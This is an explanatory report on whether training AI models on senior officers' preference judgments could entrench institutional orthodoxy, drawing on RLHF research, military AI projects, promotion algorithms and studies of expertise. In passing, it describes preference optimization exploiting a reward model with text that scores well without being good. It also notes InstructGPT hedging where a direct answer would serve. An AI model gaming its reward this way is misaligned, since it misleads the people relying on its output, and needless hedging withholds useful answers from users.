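# Training AI on an Institution's Senior Judgment: Does It Entrench Orthodoxy?

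## What is preference training, and what would entrenching an orthodoxy mean?

Preference training adjusts a language model to produce the answers human raters prefer. Raters usually see two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and developers train the model on thousands of these picks. The method became standard for chat assistants in the early 2020s. An institution can also use it to train a model to judge as its senior people do. The model may then pass on their mistakes as well as their skill, and if the seniors all make the same mistake, no rater will mark an answer down for it.

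For example, a model at a staff college might write two plans for getting a brigade across a defended river. Plan A puts all the bridging equipment at one site and surrounds it with air defence. Plan B spreads the equipment over four sites and allows for two of them failing. A colonel reads both and picks A. The software stores the task, the two plans and the pick. Over a year, several hundred officers do the same with other tasks, and engineers train the model on the stored picks. The next brigade staff that asks for a crossing plan gets something closer to A.

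The colonel and the river are invented, but the setting is realistic. In July 2026 the Army's research laboratory took COA-GPT, an experimental tool that generates and compares planning options, to a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California. The laboratory intends to refine the tool using soldiers' feedback, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). *Building a Brain of the Army Through Professional Military Education*, a proposal from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends going further and training a model on officers' choices.

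### From examples to a trained model

Training starts with imitation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to sample requests, then trained the model to produce similar answers, using some 13,000 prompts. At the staff college, the examples would be worked solutions from the school's files. After this stage, the model writes something that looks like a plan, with the right headings in the right order, but the plan may not be good.

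Imitation also needs somebody to write every good example. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. In preference training, the model therefore writes the answers and raters compare them. Some projects ask raters how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but then reduce the reply to a win or loss. If one colonel thinks Plan A is slightly tidier and another thinks Plan B would drown a battalion, the data records the same preference for Plan A. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this loss of information as the main drawback of pairwise comparison.

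A pick also shows only that one answer seemed better than the other, and Lambert notes that every answer in a comparison may be wrong. If neither plan considers going around the river, choosing between them can't show that going around would have been better.

The colonels cannot read every plan the model will write, so the engineers train a second model, called a reward model, on the colonels' picks. It gives any answer a score, and the engineers adjust it until the plans the colonels picked tend to score higher than the plans they rejected. Its scores are then used in place of the colonels' judgments, even on plans no colonel has seen, and they are based only on patterns in the colonels' picks. If the colonels kept picking plans with a single crossing site, the reward model may give higher scores for single sites, or for something else those plans had in common, such as length.

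In the next stage, the model writes a plan, the reward model scores it, and the software changes the model slightly so that high-scoring plans become more likely. For InstructGPT, this stage used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. Without a constraint, the process finds text that scores well whether or not it is good, so developers subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts from the reference model, the copy they saved before preference training began. The penalty strength, written β, sets how large the penalty is for a given amount of drift. The model keeps most of its earlier variety when β is large, but the output the reward model scores highest comes to dominate when β is small. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which there is no penalty. The best-scoring strategy is then to give the single top answer every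 time, so minority preferences disappear. If 60 of 100 colonels prefer Plan A and the reward model has learned their majority view, a model trained without a penalty gives every brigade Plan A.

Newer methods such as direct preference optimization train directly on the picks, without a separate reward model. But they keep the reference model and the penalty strength, so the same question about minorities arises.

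Developers usually repeat these steps, collecting new comparisons on the latest model's output and training again each time. In the second year, the colonels would be comparing plans from a model that had already learned their preferences. Plans like B would appear less often, so an officer who might have changed her mind after seeing a good four-site plan might never see one.

Preference training is worth the effort only where answers can't be checked automatically. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, distinguishes three kinds of training: imitation, which teaches form; preference training, which teaches taste using a learned judge; and training against a program such as a unit test. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model trained the third way. It explains that every task in the reinforcement-learning data had an unambiguous check, so the developers needed no reward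 model and avoided the errors one would introduce. A plan for a river crossing can't be checked this way, and preference training remains in use for the many tasks like it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the paid workers who help improve its models.

### Two ways for raters to be wrong

A trained model reflects the preferences of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had fitted InstructGPT to their contractors' preferences and their own. Their own preferences shaped the written instructions, and they had selected the contractors partly for agreeing with them. Even so, the contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time.

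Disagreement of that kind is partly noise, meaning errors that vary from rater to rater and average out. Suppose a crossing plan has a 50 percent chance of success, and officers' estimates typically miss by 12 points in either direction. If their errors are independent, the average of 16 officers' estimates will typically be off by 3 points, and the average of 144 by 1. Averaging doesn't remove an error that the officers share. If every officer also overrates single-site crossings by 15 points, perhaps because none of them has attempted one with drones overhead, the average will settle near 65 percent, and adding raters will make that wrong figure look more precise.

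Agreement statistics alone cannot separate sound shared judgment from shared error. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models carry out mission analysis, the step of military planning in which a staff states the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Mission analysis has no single correct answer, so experts wrote 1,257 pass/fail requirements for ten invented crises. Four planners with formal credentials in joint military education then graded the same 190 items. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they split two against two on 26 items. The planners were grading against written requirements, so a colonel choosing between whole plans probably has more room to differ. The figure is good evidence against the idea that military experts think alike about everything. It is little help in detecting shared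 error, because the planners may have been all right or all wrong on the items where they agreed.

### Orthodoxy, blind spot and entrenchment

In this report, an orthodoxy is a belief, true or false, that most senior people in an institution share and that its members are expected to hold. If most colonels believe something but captains can disagree without hurting their careers, that belief is not an orthodoxy.

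A blind spot is an orthodoxy, or a shared failure to consider something, that is mistaken and goes untested inside the institution. Failures to consider something are harder to find than mistaken orthodoxies. In about six in ten cases where models fell short of a requirement in MA-Bench, the brief had left the point out, so checking it sentence by sentence would have revealed nothing wrong. Colonels comparing two plans face a similar problem when both plans leave out something that none of the colonels would have thought of.

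A model entrenches an orthodoxy if people hold it more widely, more confidently or for longer than they would have without the model. Suppose 80 percent of captains believe in single-site crossings today and 80 percent still do in five years. If the share would have fallen to 60 percent without the model, the model has entrenched the belief by 20 points, even though surveys of captains would show no change.

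Doctrine, unlike orthodoxy, is an official text that lets large numbers of people act together, and an officer can follow it faithfully while thinking parts of it mistaken. Doctrine often records an orthodoxy, but an army can publish a new manual long before its colonels believe it. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use American joint doctrine as the standard for a good brief, and they add that it specifies what a mission analysis should contain but not what a particular set of documents implies. Following the manual accurately is therefore not evidence that a model has entrenched an orthodoxy. A test for entrenchment should examine the beliefs reflected in the model's answers to cases the manual leaves open.

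Expertise is harder to separate from orthodoxy, since experts also agree with one another, often because they are right. But expertise predicts results better than chance or a simple rule, while an orthodoxy can survive without predicting anything. Most senior officers presumably have some expertise and some orthodox beliefs, and a model trained on their picks learns both.

Political bias concerns parties and public controversies, and Anthropic tests for it under a separate heading, "political bias and even-handedness". A model could treat every political party fairly and still recommend a single crossing site to every brigade that asked.

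Three invented beliefs illustrate these definitions. In the first, every colonel believes that a brigade will stall on the far bank of a river if it outruns its fuel and ammunition. This belief is an orthodoxy, and it is true. A model that spreads it entrenches it in the sense above, but also helps the army, at least until a change in supply makes the belief false.

In the second, every colonel believes that a camouflaged headquarters of eighty vehicles can safely stay in one place for a day. Suppose enemy sensors would find it within an hour, and nobody has noticed because exercise rules forbid attacks on headquarters. Their belief would then be a blind spot, and entrenching it could get people killed. If the army changed the rules and published the results, the belief might persist for years as a false orthodoxy, but it would no longer be a blind spot because it would have been tested.

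The third belief is that night crossings are safer than day crossings. Suppose this is also false, but only 55 colonels in 100 believe it, the other 45 think night crossings are reckless, and captains can argue either side without harming their careers. The belief is then an error but not an orthodoxy. A model trained with a weak penalty might still recommend night crossings almost every time, and captains who relied on it might never hear the case against doing so. The model would then have created an orthodoxy on a question the institution was still debating. Strictly, this isn't entrenchment, because there was no orthodoxy to entrench, but it raises the same worry and the same tests would detect it.

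### Four questions that evidence can answer

Training on senior judgment entrenches a blind spot only if senior raters share errors, training keeps those errors, and the model spreads them among the people who use it. These three conditions need to be tested separately, as does whether a different choice of raters would do better.

To find out whether seniors share errors, researchers need cases whose outcomes can be checked, such as exercises that haven't been run yet or historical battles with the names removed. They can then see whether the seniors' errors vary or tend in the same direction. Junior officers and outsiders should judge the same cases, because an error that everyone makes isn't specific to the institution's senior ranks.

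To test whether training keeps the errors, engineers could train one copy of a starting model on the seniors' actual picks and another on picks with a known error corrected, at several penalty strengths, and compare both with the reference model. That comparison matters because the reference model has already learned from a great deal of military writing and may favour single-site crossings before any colonel has picked anything. In that case the raters did not introduce the error, and a better panel could at most remove it. InstructGPT offers a hint that raters' habits do carry over. It tended to hedge when a direct answer would have served, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this came from their instruction to reward humility. They did not isolate the cause, though, and a habit of style may be easier to pass on than a belief about headquarters.

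To test whether the model spreads an orthodoxy among officers, an army could randomly assign staffs to work with the trained model, the untrained one or neither, and measure what officers believe before the trial, after it, and again some months after the model is removed. The fair comparison is with ordinary military life, in which the same colonels already teach, grade and promote the same captains. If captains who use the model end up no more convinced of the orthodoxy than captains who learn from the colonels directly, the model has not entrenched it.

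Comparing raters means training otherwise identical models on the picks of different panels, such as seniors, juniors, outsiders or a mixture, and scoring the resulting plans against outcomes that none of the panels supplied. If colonels score the plans, the model trained on colonels' picks has an advantage. New judges do not fully solve this problem. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers. That is good evidence that the model had learned more than its own raters' quirks, but a second panel that shared the first panel's error would have approved of the model just as much.

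## Which institutions train models on their senior people's judgment?

The CSIS plan to train a language model on Army officers' judgment has not been carried out, but narrower systems that learn from experts' decisions already exist. The Army screens candidates for battalion command with an algorithm fitted to past scores, and OpenAI turns physicians' reviews of ChatGPT's answers into grading criteria. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tested software that imitates the priorities of individual medics. Whether a system can learn an error that its experts share depends on whose judgment it learns from and in what form.

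### The plan to train on Army classrooms

Benjamin Jensen, who wrote the CSIS plan, argues that commercial developers train their models on data with little connection to land warfare, so the models misjudge terrain, tempo and tactical nuance. He complains that most of them were trained on more text about the Kardashian family than about the corps commanders of the Second World War. Army schools could supply the missing data, because officers there solve planning problems all year.

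Jensen wants every school to record that work. The record would include courses of action (the Army's term for candidate plans), officers' reasons for their decisions, and critiques by red teams, which attack a plan as an enemy would. Engineers would turn the record into preference data and use the best students' work as the reward signal. The trained models would then help staffs plan at every level from squad to theatre army.

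Many of the contributors would be fairly junior, because the proposal covers courses for captains as well as the senior service colleges, which teach lieutenant colonels and colonels. Senior judgment enters mainly through the schools' grades, which the Army would use to restrict the data to "the upper half" of the profession. Suppose a captain submits a plan with four crossing sites, and her instructor marks it down because he believes in using a single site. The model then learns nothing from her plan, or learns to avoid plans like it. So the instructors' orthodoxy can shape the data even if captains wrote every plan in it.

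How far that happens depends on what the schools reward. Jensen would cut lectures and have students play wargames against one another and against AI opponents that follow enemy doctrine. An instructor who grades by the outcome has less room for personal taste than one who marks a written plan, although someone still has to write the rules of the game.

In Jensen's plan, the leading role went to Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), then responsible for the Army's doctrine and schools. It would collect the data, label it with doctrinal categories such as the principles of war, and set the benchmarks for the trained models. An idea that fits none of the categories might be hard to label and therefore easily lost. The Army has since closed TRADOC, and *Turning the page* (Borgeson, 2025) describes the ceremony. Doctrine, training and education now come under the Combined Arms Command at Fort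 Leavenworth, Kansas, according to *U.S. Army Combined Arms Center Redesignated as U.S. Army Combined Arms Command* (Woode, 2025). One headquarters could therefore still end up in charge of both the doctrine manuals and the models.

The plan has safeguards. Red-team critiques would add some dissent to the training data. TRADOC would also convene expert review panels, compare results from different schools and run adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a model fail. Officers would earn credit for finding scenarios the machines missed. Jensen (2025) adds in *Building a New Brain*, a later version of the argument, that officers must be able to challenge the algorithms' output, even as the algorithms learn from the military's "best thinkers".

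Comparing schools could expose a belief peculiar to one of them, but not a belief they all teach, which expert reviewers from the same schools would probably share. Jensen also wants the Army to work with outside bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but their job would be to keep development in line with AI safety standards, not to judge whether a river crossing would work.

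His premise that general-purpose models are ignorant looks weaker than it did. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College* reports that in early 2026, three faculty panels at the college gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok its oral examination without supplying the core course materials, and all four passed. Discussing strategy with professors is different from planning a brigade's river crossing, so these models may still need military training. But if they already know much of the material, more of what that training adds would be the institution's taste rather than knowledge.

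Some schools have tried parts of Jensen's idea. At Marine Corps University, where he also teaches, a 2018 effort called Project Athena used wargame tournaments to generate human data for machine-made courses of action. Tracy and Jensen (2026) describe this and later AI experiments there in *The Next School of War*, but they report no language model trained on students' preferences. In a November 2025 exercise at the Army's Command and General Staff College, students met to check an AI's account of how the enemy would react (Hauck 2026, *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*). Corrections from such checks would make good preference data if a college stored them.

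### What the Pentagon's tailored models learn from

The Pentagon moved towards training its own versions of commercial models in 2026. In March, The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reported that companies such as OpenAI and xAI would be able to train on secret material in accredited data centres. Until then, their models could only read it. Fortune (2026) describes the older arrangement, in which a model looks up documents in a walled-off library to answer a question. Training on the documents, unlike looking them up, changes the model itself. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* explains that the result would be separate versions for military use.

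The material includes surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. Assessments contain analysts' judgment, and a model that learns to write similar ones may pick up the analysts' assumptions. It would do so by imitation, though, and the plan doesn't require anyone to choose between two answers.

It is hard to tell from public descriptions of the Pentagon's AI products whether the models were trained on officers' judgment. In August 2026 the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, a portal meant for more than three million military members, civilian employees and contractors. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that officials called the new ChatGPT "tailored to warfighter needs". It supports unclassified paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. In September, Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised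 to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, referred to "military-tuned" models. Both phrases could mean training on officers' choices, but they could just as easily mean secure hosting and a suitable set of features.

The Army is building VICTOR, a platform that draws on a wider group than senior officers. It combines a discussion forum with a chatbot that links its answers to insights from other service members, according to NDTV's *US Army Tests AI Chatbot To Guide Soldiers On Battlefield Decisions*. A sergeant's post about jamming drones could therefore inform an answer to a colonel. According to U.S. Army Combined Arms Command's *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (2026), the command manages the project, so the headquarters that oversees doctrine also runs the forum. The command's influence on the answers would depend on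 how it moderates the posts.

AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT*, an article by an Army program manager, describes preference training proper, in which experienced analysts with security clearances correct and rank a model's answers. It names no system that works this way. The Army laboratory has a more concrete example in COA-GPT, which it intends to refine with soldiers' feedback, although soldiers are a broader group than senior officers.

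Two reports go further, but neither is reliable enough to count as an established case. In *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)*, Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali (2026) say they trained a planning model on 12,340 expert choices between pairs of strategic plans, and that the senior strategists on their panel held the rank of colonel or above. This would be almost exactly the practice in question. But they give the size of the training text as 2 billion tokens (word fragments) and say the model processed 2.048 trillion, which would mean going through the same text about a thousand times. That discrepancy is too large for the paper to serve as evidence that anyone has built the system.

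The other report, Chen's 2024 *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander*, describes a virtual commander at a college of the National Defence University in Shijiazhuang. It led computer war games involving all branches of the Chinese military, and its makers modelled it on human commanders' experience, thought patterns and personality, including their flaws. They kept it inside a laboratory because Chinese rules reserve command for people. If the description is right, the designers copied commanders' weaknesses on purpose, perhaps to make the simulation realistic. The report appeared in the South China Morning Post, and Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argues that the newspaper overstated another Chinese military paper on AI, which is a reason to treat the virtual commander as a lead to follow up.

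### Models that predict a board's scores

The US Army's use of senior judgment to choose battalion commanders is much better documented. Officers who want to command a battalion first need an invitation to the Command Assessment Program, a demanding round of tests and interviews. Senior officers used to travel to Fort Knox, Kentucky, to read the candidates' files, which took up to eight weeks. For the fiscal 2025 commands, an algorithm and a morning of human checking produced the invitation list in under 18 hours, according to DefenseScoop's *How the Army built an algorithm to generate invitations*.

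The algorithm scores an officer's past evaluation reports using a short narrative by a superior and two boxes in which superiors rank the officer against others. The Army caps the share of officers who can get the top box. Its data scientists trained the algorithm on about 300,000 evaluations, using a random forest, a method that combines the outputs of many decision trees. The algorithm's score was within half a point of a human's for 96.4 percent of evaluations.

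That figure measures agreement with earlier scorers. DefenseScoop does not give the length of the scale, so it is hard to know how impressive half a point is. Superiors wrote the reports, other officers scored them, and the algorithm learned to predict the scores. The training data did not record how well anyone went on to command a battalion.

The Army's algorithm predicts scores, which differs from preference training. It writes no text, nobody compares pairs of its answers, and there is no reference model or penalty. It is used only at the start of the process, before people assess the officers in person. It still fits the broader description of a model trained to judge as an institution's senior people do, and the Army has used it in real career decisions.

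When the team looked at cases where the algorithm and a human reviewer disagreed widely, it found some where a harsh reviewer had marked a file down and the algorithm's score seemed fairer. A model fitted to many reviewers' scores averages out one reviewer's harshness, but not errors that the reviewers share. Col. Kristin Saling, whose office built the algorithm, said that women's and minority officers' files scored lower than white men's, and that the Army didn't yet know how much of the gap came from unequal access to prestigious branches. The team kept race and gender out of the training data, but an algorithm that accurately predicts past scores can still reproduce the gap.

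One year, the Army's algorithm wrongly left military intelligence officers off the list. People had to add more than 30 officers, Maj. Gen. Hope Rampy said in Task & Purpose's *Army promotion boards will use AI to ‘augment’ selection process*. The Army had withheld officers' branches from the algorithm to prevent bias between branches, but the error still occurred because evaluators in some branches word their reports differently.

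The algorithm had learned a link between certain phrases and high scores that did not hold in every branch. The evidence suggests that this error did not come from a blind spot among the seniors, because the people who checked the list knew that the missing officers were good. Anyone who knows the officers in a branch can notice a missing name, but a missing idea in a battle plan would be harder for readers to notice because it leaves no obvious gap.

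The Army has continued to develop the approach. Its officials told Task & Purpose that they were piloting automated screening for enlisted promotion boards and would need authority from Congress before using it to select officers for promotion.

The research organisation RAND has built a prototype of a similar tool for the Air Force. In *The Personnel Records Scoring System*, Schulker, Williams and colleagues (2024) used the text of performance reports to predict which officers would become lieutenant colonels and colonels, and what scores officers would get from a board that considers them for further education. Simple models that checked only whether certain terms appeared did about as well as deep learning. Expert raters recognised the terms as meaningful, so the models had apparently learned the coded language that the boards look for.

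An update, *Improving the Personnel Records Scoring System* (Hyde, Lim and colleagues, 2025), added enlisted personnel and recommended that the Air Force put the tool into operation. It presents the tool as an "objective benchmark" for comparing raters' actual decisions and suggests exploring automated feedback to personnel. Both uses could make past judgments more influential. A board that promoted an unusual officer for good reasons would look like an outlier compared with earlier boards, and airmen who followed the feedback would build the careers those boards had rewarded. However, analysts can inspect which phrases raise scores in the simpler models, which would be much harder to learn from a human board.

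### Aligning to one medic at a time

DARPA's In the Moment program deals with decisions on which experts disagree. According to DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), developers normally test an algorithm against answers that experts accept as right. The program needed another standard because in battlefield triage, where medics decide whom to treat first, competent people reach different decisions and there is no agreed right answer.

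DARPA proposed evaluating decision-making algorithms with a method from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where the edge of an organ lies, so researchers collect outlines from many of them and check whether an algorithm's outline falls within the spread. DARPA's version would give trusted people and algorithms the same hard scenarios and compare their responses. This approach allows for disagreement among experts, but it can't detect an error they all share. If every radiologist draws the edge a centimetre too far out, an algorithm that does the same will pass and an accurate one may fail.

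The program tries to align software with experts' "key decision-making attributes", which DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* defines as factors other than competence that shape an expert's difficult choices. Examples are the expert's values, how much information they need before deciding, and how they handle uncertainty. The program began with triage and added cyber defence in 2025.

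A British trial in October 2025 applied the method to military medics. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK government's defence laboratory, Dstl, describes how researchers used desktop scenarios and virtual reality to measure each participant's priorities. Some medics might, for example, treat an injured victim before an injured attacker, or favour a casualty from their own military background when the injuries were comparable. An AI then played a lead medic whose priorities either matched or clashed with the participant's. Participants reviewed its decisions without knowing an AI had made them, and said whether they would delegate to that medic.

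Aligning software to one person at a time protects minority views better than training on a pooled majority. If 60 of 100 medics prioritize length of life, the other 40 can still have software that prioritizes quality of life. But the program measures success by whether people are willing to delegate, and a medic who makes the same mistake as the software has no reason to distrust it. The design also tries to separate attributes from competence, but a colonel's choice between two crossing plans mixes them, and an engineer can't tell from the choice alone whether it reflects skill, caution or a false belief about drones.

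### Physicians as graders

Medicine is the clearest large-scale example outside the armed forces. OpenAI works with more than 260 physicians in 60 countries, who have reviewed over 700,000 sample answers for qualities such as accuracy, clarity and caution. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) says their feedback becomes rubrics (lists of criteria) for measuring the models. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that executives said the physicians also help to train the health features. These physicians represent a profession, and no single hospital promoted them. They are a more varied group than the colonels of one army, although medical training may give them some errors in common.

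Other researchers train models on rubrics of this kind. HealthBench, a public test from OpenAI, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, according to *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025). The experiments in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) used 4,000 of the conversations to train several small language models, while a larger model graded their answers against the physicians' criteria.

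A checklist is easier to challenge than a colonel's pick because the expert's criteria are written down, so anyone can read one, look up the evidence and object to it. But physicians can't write a criterion for something none of them has considered, and a colonel's pick has the same weakness. OpenAI also had one group of physicians write answers and another group compare them with a model's, and the second group rated the model's answers higher. This is good evidence that the model meets the profession's standards, but it doesn't show whether patients who followed the advice got better.

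*RubricsTree* (2026) describes training that used only the HealthBench criteria on which physicians strongly agreed, such as when to send someone to emergency care. DARPA chose nearly the opposite kind of case. The researchers wanted a reliable training signal, and for advice about emergencies, agreement among physicians is probably a good guide to what is right. But because the filter selects only for agreement, a mistake that nearly every physician made would pass it more easily than a correct view that divided them.

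## How good is senior judgment, and how are seniors selected?

Senior officers judge some military matters very well and others little better than anyone else would. Research on expertise explains much of the difference. People learn to judge accurately when situations recur and they soon find out whether they were right, but a long career doesn't guarantee either condition. Selection can also cause problems, because armies choose senior officers through boards of officers who are already senior, and a group chosen that way can share a mistake even if every member is able.

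### The case for learning from experienced people

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied how the commanders of firefighting companies decide what to do at a fire. Most of the time the commanders thought of only one option, not the two that the researchers had expected them to compare. The commanders recognised the kind of fire they were facing, imagined carrying out a plan, and changed or dropped it if they foresaw a problem. They could do this because they had more than a decade of real and imagined fires to draw on. Researchers later found the same pattern in military command and control.

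Klein then joined Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist better known for showing how intuition fails, to work out when people should trust it. Their article, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), also describes nurses in neonatal intensive care who could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test turned positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how, but interviewers eventually drew out the cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

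Preference training suits this kind of knowledge because raters only have to choose, without explaining why. When a colonel rejects a crossing plan because something about the approach road bothers him, he supplies information he might never have been able to put in a manual.

A model can also do better than the people it copies. In a 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's judgments, then compared model and clinician on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to noise, since a clinician may judge the same file differently on different days, while the model applies the clinician's usual rule every time. An army could expect a similar gain from a model that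 left out a tired colonel's lapses, but the model would keep any errors in his usual rule.

### Which military judgments deserve trust

Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer cues that reliably predict what happens next, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

Gunnery meets both conditions. A crew fires, sees within seconds where the round lands, and fires again. Logistics comes close, because vehicles burn fuel at fairly steady rates and a planner who underestimates will learn of the mistake within days. Kahneman and Klein add that logistics specialists, like engineers and weather forecasters, usually refuse to judge matters outside their competence.

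Casualty care gives medics clear feedback on some decisions but not others. A medic sees at once whether a tourniquet has stopped the bleeding. But a helicopter then takes the patient away, and the medic may never learn whether treating someone else first would have saved more lives. Kahneman and Klein call skill at some parts of a job but not others "fractionated expertise", and they think most professionals have it. They cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, which found expertise among test pilots and photo interpreters but poor performance among intelligence analysts and personnel selectors. Armed forces have people in all four occupations.

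The opening of a new kind of war fails both conditions. Familiar cues may no longer predict the same outcomes, and an officer may see one such opening in a career, or none. Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker, as uncertain but regular enough that the best moves reliably improve the odds. That counts in favour of senior officers. But a poker player sees thousands of hands from the same deck, while a colonel who learned river crossings before cheap drones practised for a different kind of war.

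Exercises supply some of the missing practice, but they can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. Similarly, an exercise whose rules forbid attacks on headquarters reinforces the colonels' belief, every year, that a headquarters can safely stay in one place.

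The colonels' confidence would not reveal the problem. People tend to feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy, and an unskilled hunch feels the same as a skilled one. *Changing Minds in the Army* (Gerras and Wong, 2013) mentions a researcher who asked a group of senior Army leaders for an example of their intuition being wrong, and none of them offered one. Engineers who gave more weight to raters' most confident picks could therefore amplify mistakes.

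### What forecasting records show

The best-known evidence against relying on standing comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' forecasts of political and economic events and compared them with what happened. He gathered 82,361 predictions from 284 experts, according to a review of his later book, *Superforecasting*. About 15 percent of the events they gave little or no chance did happen, and about 27 percent of the events they considered sure things did not. On long-range political questions, the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

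Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts who drew on many small ideas and readily changed their minds did better than those who applied one big idea everywhere. Simple rules that projected the recent past forward beat the experts as a group. Collins also cites the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that Tetlock was too hard on experts.

Kahneman and Klein argued that nobody can forecast politics over the long term, but Tetlock's later work suggests that this was too sweeping. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored judgments that forecasters had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation, but not at predicting changes to national borders. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*,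 describes the specialists' success even 25 years out as the surprise finding. Perhaps weapons programs take long enough and leave enough signs for specialists to learn the pattern, while borders change for too many different reasons.

Tetlock's experts were mostly civilians, but a newer study tested people much closer to the senior raters an army would use. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) covers 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, most of them at colleges that officers attend around the rank of colonel. Each official assigned probabilities to 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time, and statements they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. Ninety-six percent of the officials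 would have scored better if they had been less certain in every answer.

All nineteen groups in the study were overconfident, but the error is not peculiar to the institution, since 775 members of the public who took one of the surveys were about as overconfident. Replacing colonels with outsiders would therefore not have helped much, whereas two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence. The survey measured quick intuitions rather than staff work, although a rater who compares dozens of pairs of plans in an afternoon may also be relying on quick intuition. The comparison with the public does not show whether colonels judge better than captains.

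### How selection narrows the pool

As a young man in the Israel Defense Forces, Kahneman interviewed and tested candidates for officer training and felt certain he could tell how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt certain after learning this.

Promotion boards also judge potential, usually from files. An article in War on the Rocks describes a recent Marine Corps board for promotion to colonel whose eight voting members had six days to consider 737 officers, or less than five minutes per officer. A board working at that speed has to rely heavily on what an officer's past superiors wrote, so those superiors' tastes affect promotion at every stage of a career.

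Gerras and Wong, both professors at the Army War College, looked at openness, one of the five broad traits in the standard model of personality and one that selection might affect. People who score high on it tend to be curious, comfortable with novelty and willing to hear opposing views. The lieutenant colonels and colonels at the college scored lower than the general American population, and those the Army had picked to command brigades scored lower still.

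The direction of both differences is plausible, but neither comparison comes with a sample size, a score or a measure of the gap, so the size of the effect is unknown. The comparison with the public also can't separate the effect of promotion from the effect of who joins, and Gerras and Wong suspect that less open people are more likely to sign up. The brigade-command comparison is better evidence about selection because it compares senior officers with one another. But it rests on briefings by the college's commandants, which Gerras and Wong checked with the institute that had collected the data.

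Two other studies give the claim some indirect support. In *Modeling Attrition in a Military Selection*, candidates who scored higher on traits related to openness were less likely to complete an eight-week selection course, and the difference arose mainly in the first week. But the study covered candidates on a physically demanding course, not colonels. In civilian life the relationship seems to be the opposite. *Openness to Experience as a Predictor and Outcome of Upward Job Changes* links a one-unit rise in openness to a 39 percent higher likelihood of moving up into a managerial or professional job.

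The numbers on intelligence and promotion are firmer. *Intellectual Capital* (Spain, Mohundro and Banks, 2015) reports an analysis of 13 years of West Point graduates that used college-entrance test scores as a proxy for cognitive ability. Officers one standard deviation higher in ability had 29 percent lower odds of early promotion to major, 18 percent lower odds of early promotion to lieutenant colonel, and 32 percent lower odds of selection for battalion command. If 10 percent of officers of average ability made major early, about 7 percent of those one standard deviation higher would.

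The analysis controlled for sex, ethnicity, branch, months deployed, and academic and physical scores at West Point, among other things. Controlling for academic scores makes the result harder to interpret. If two cadets earn the same grades, the one with much higher test scores has probably worked less hard, and a board might later pass over that cadet for lack of effort rather than for intelligence. Spain and colleagues tried to rule this out by grouping cadets by their grades for military performance, and the pattern held in every group. But those grades measure motivation for soldiering better than they measure general diligence.

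Spain, Mohundro and Banks offer four explanations of their own:

- Bright officers may spend more time at graduate school and so collect fewer evaluations from tactical jobs.
- Their superiors may favour people like themselves, or take questions for disloyalty.
- The officers may sense that the Army doesn't value ideas and stop trying.
- They may simply be worse at junior jobs, and might still make better generals.

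Only the second explanation involves seniors filtering out people who disagree with them, but the first and third would also reduce the number of unusual thinkers.

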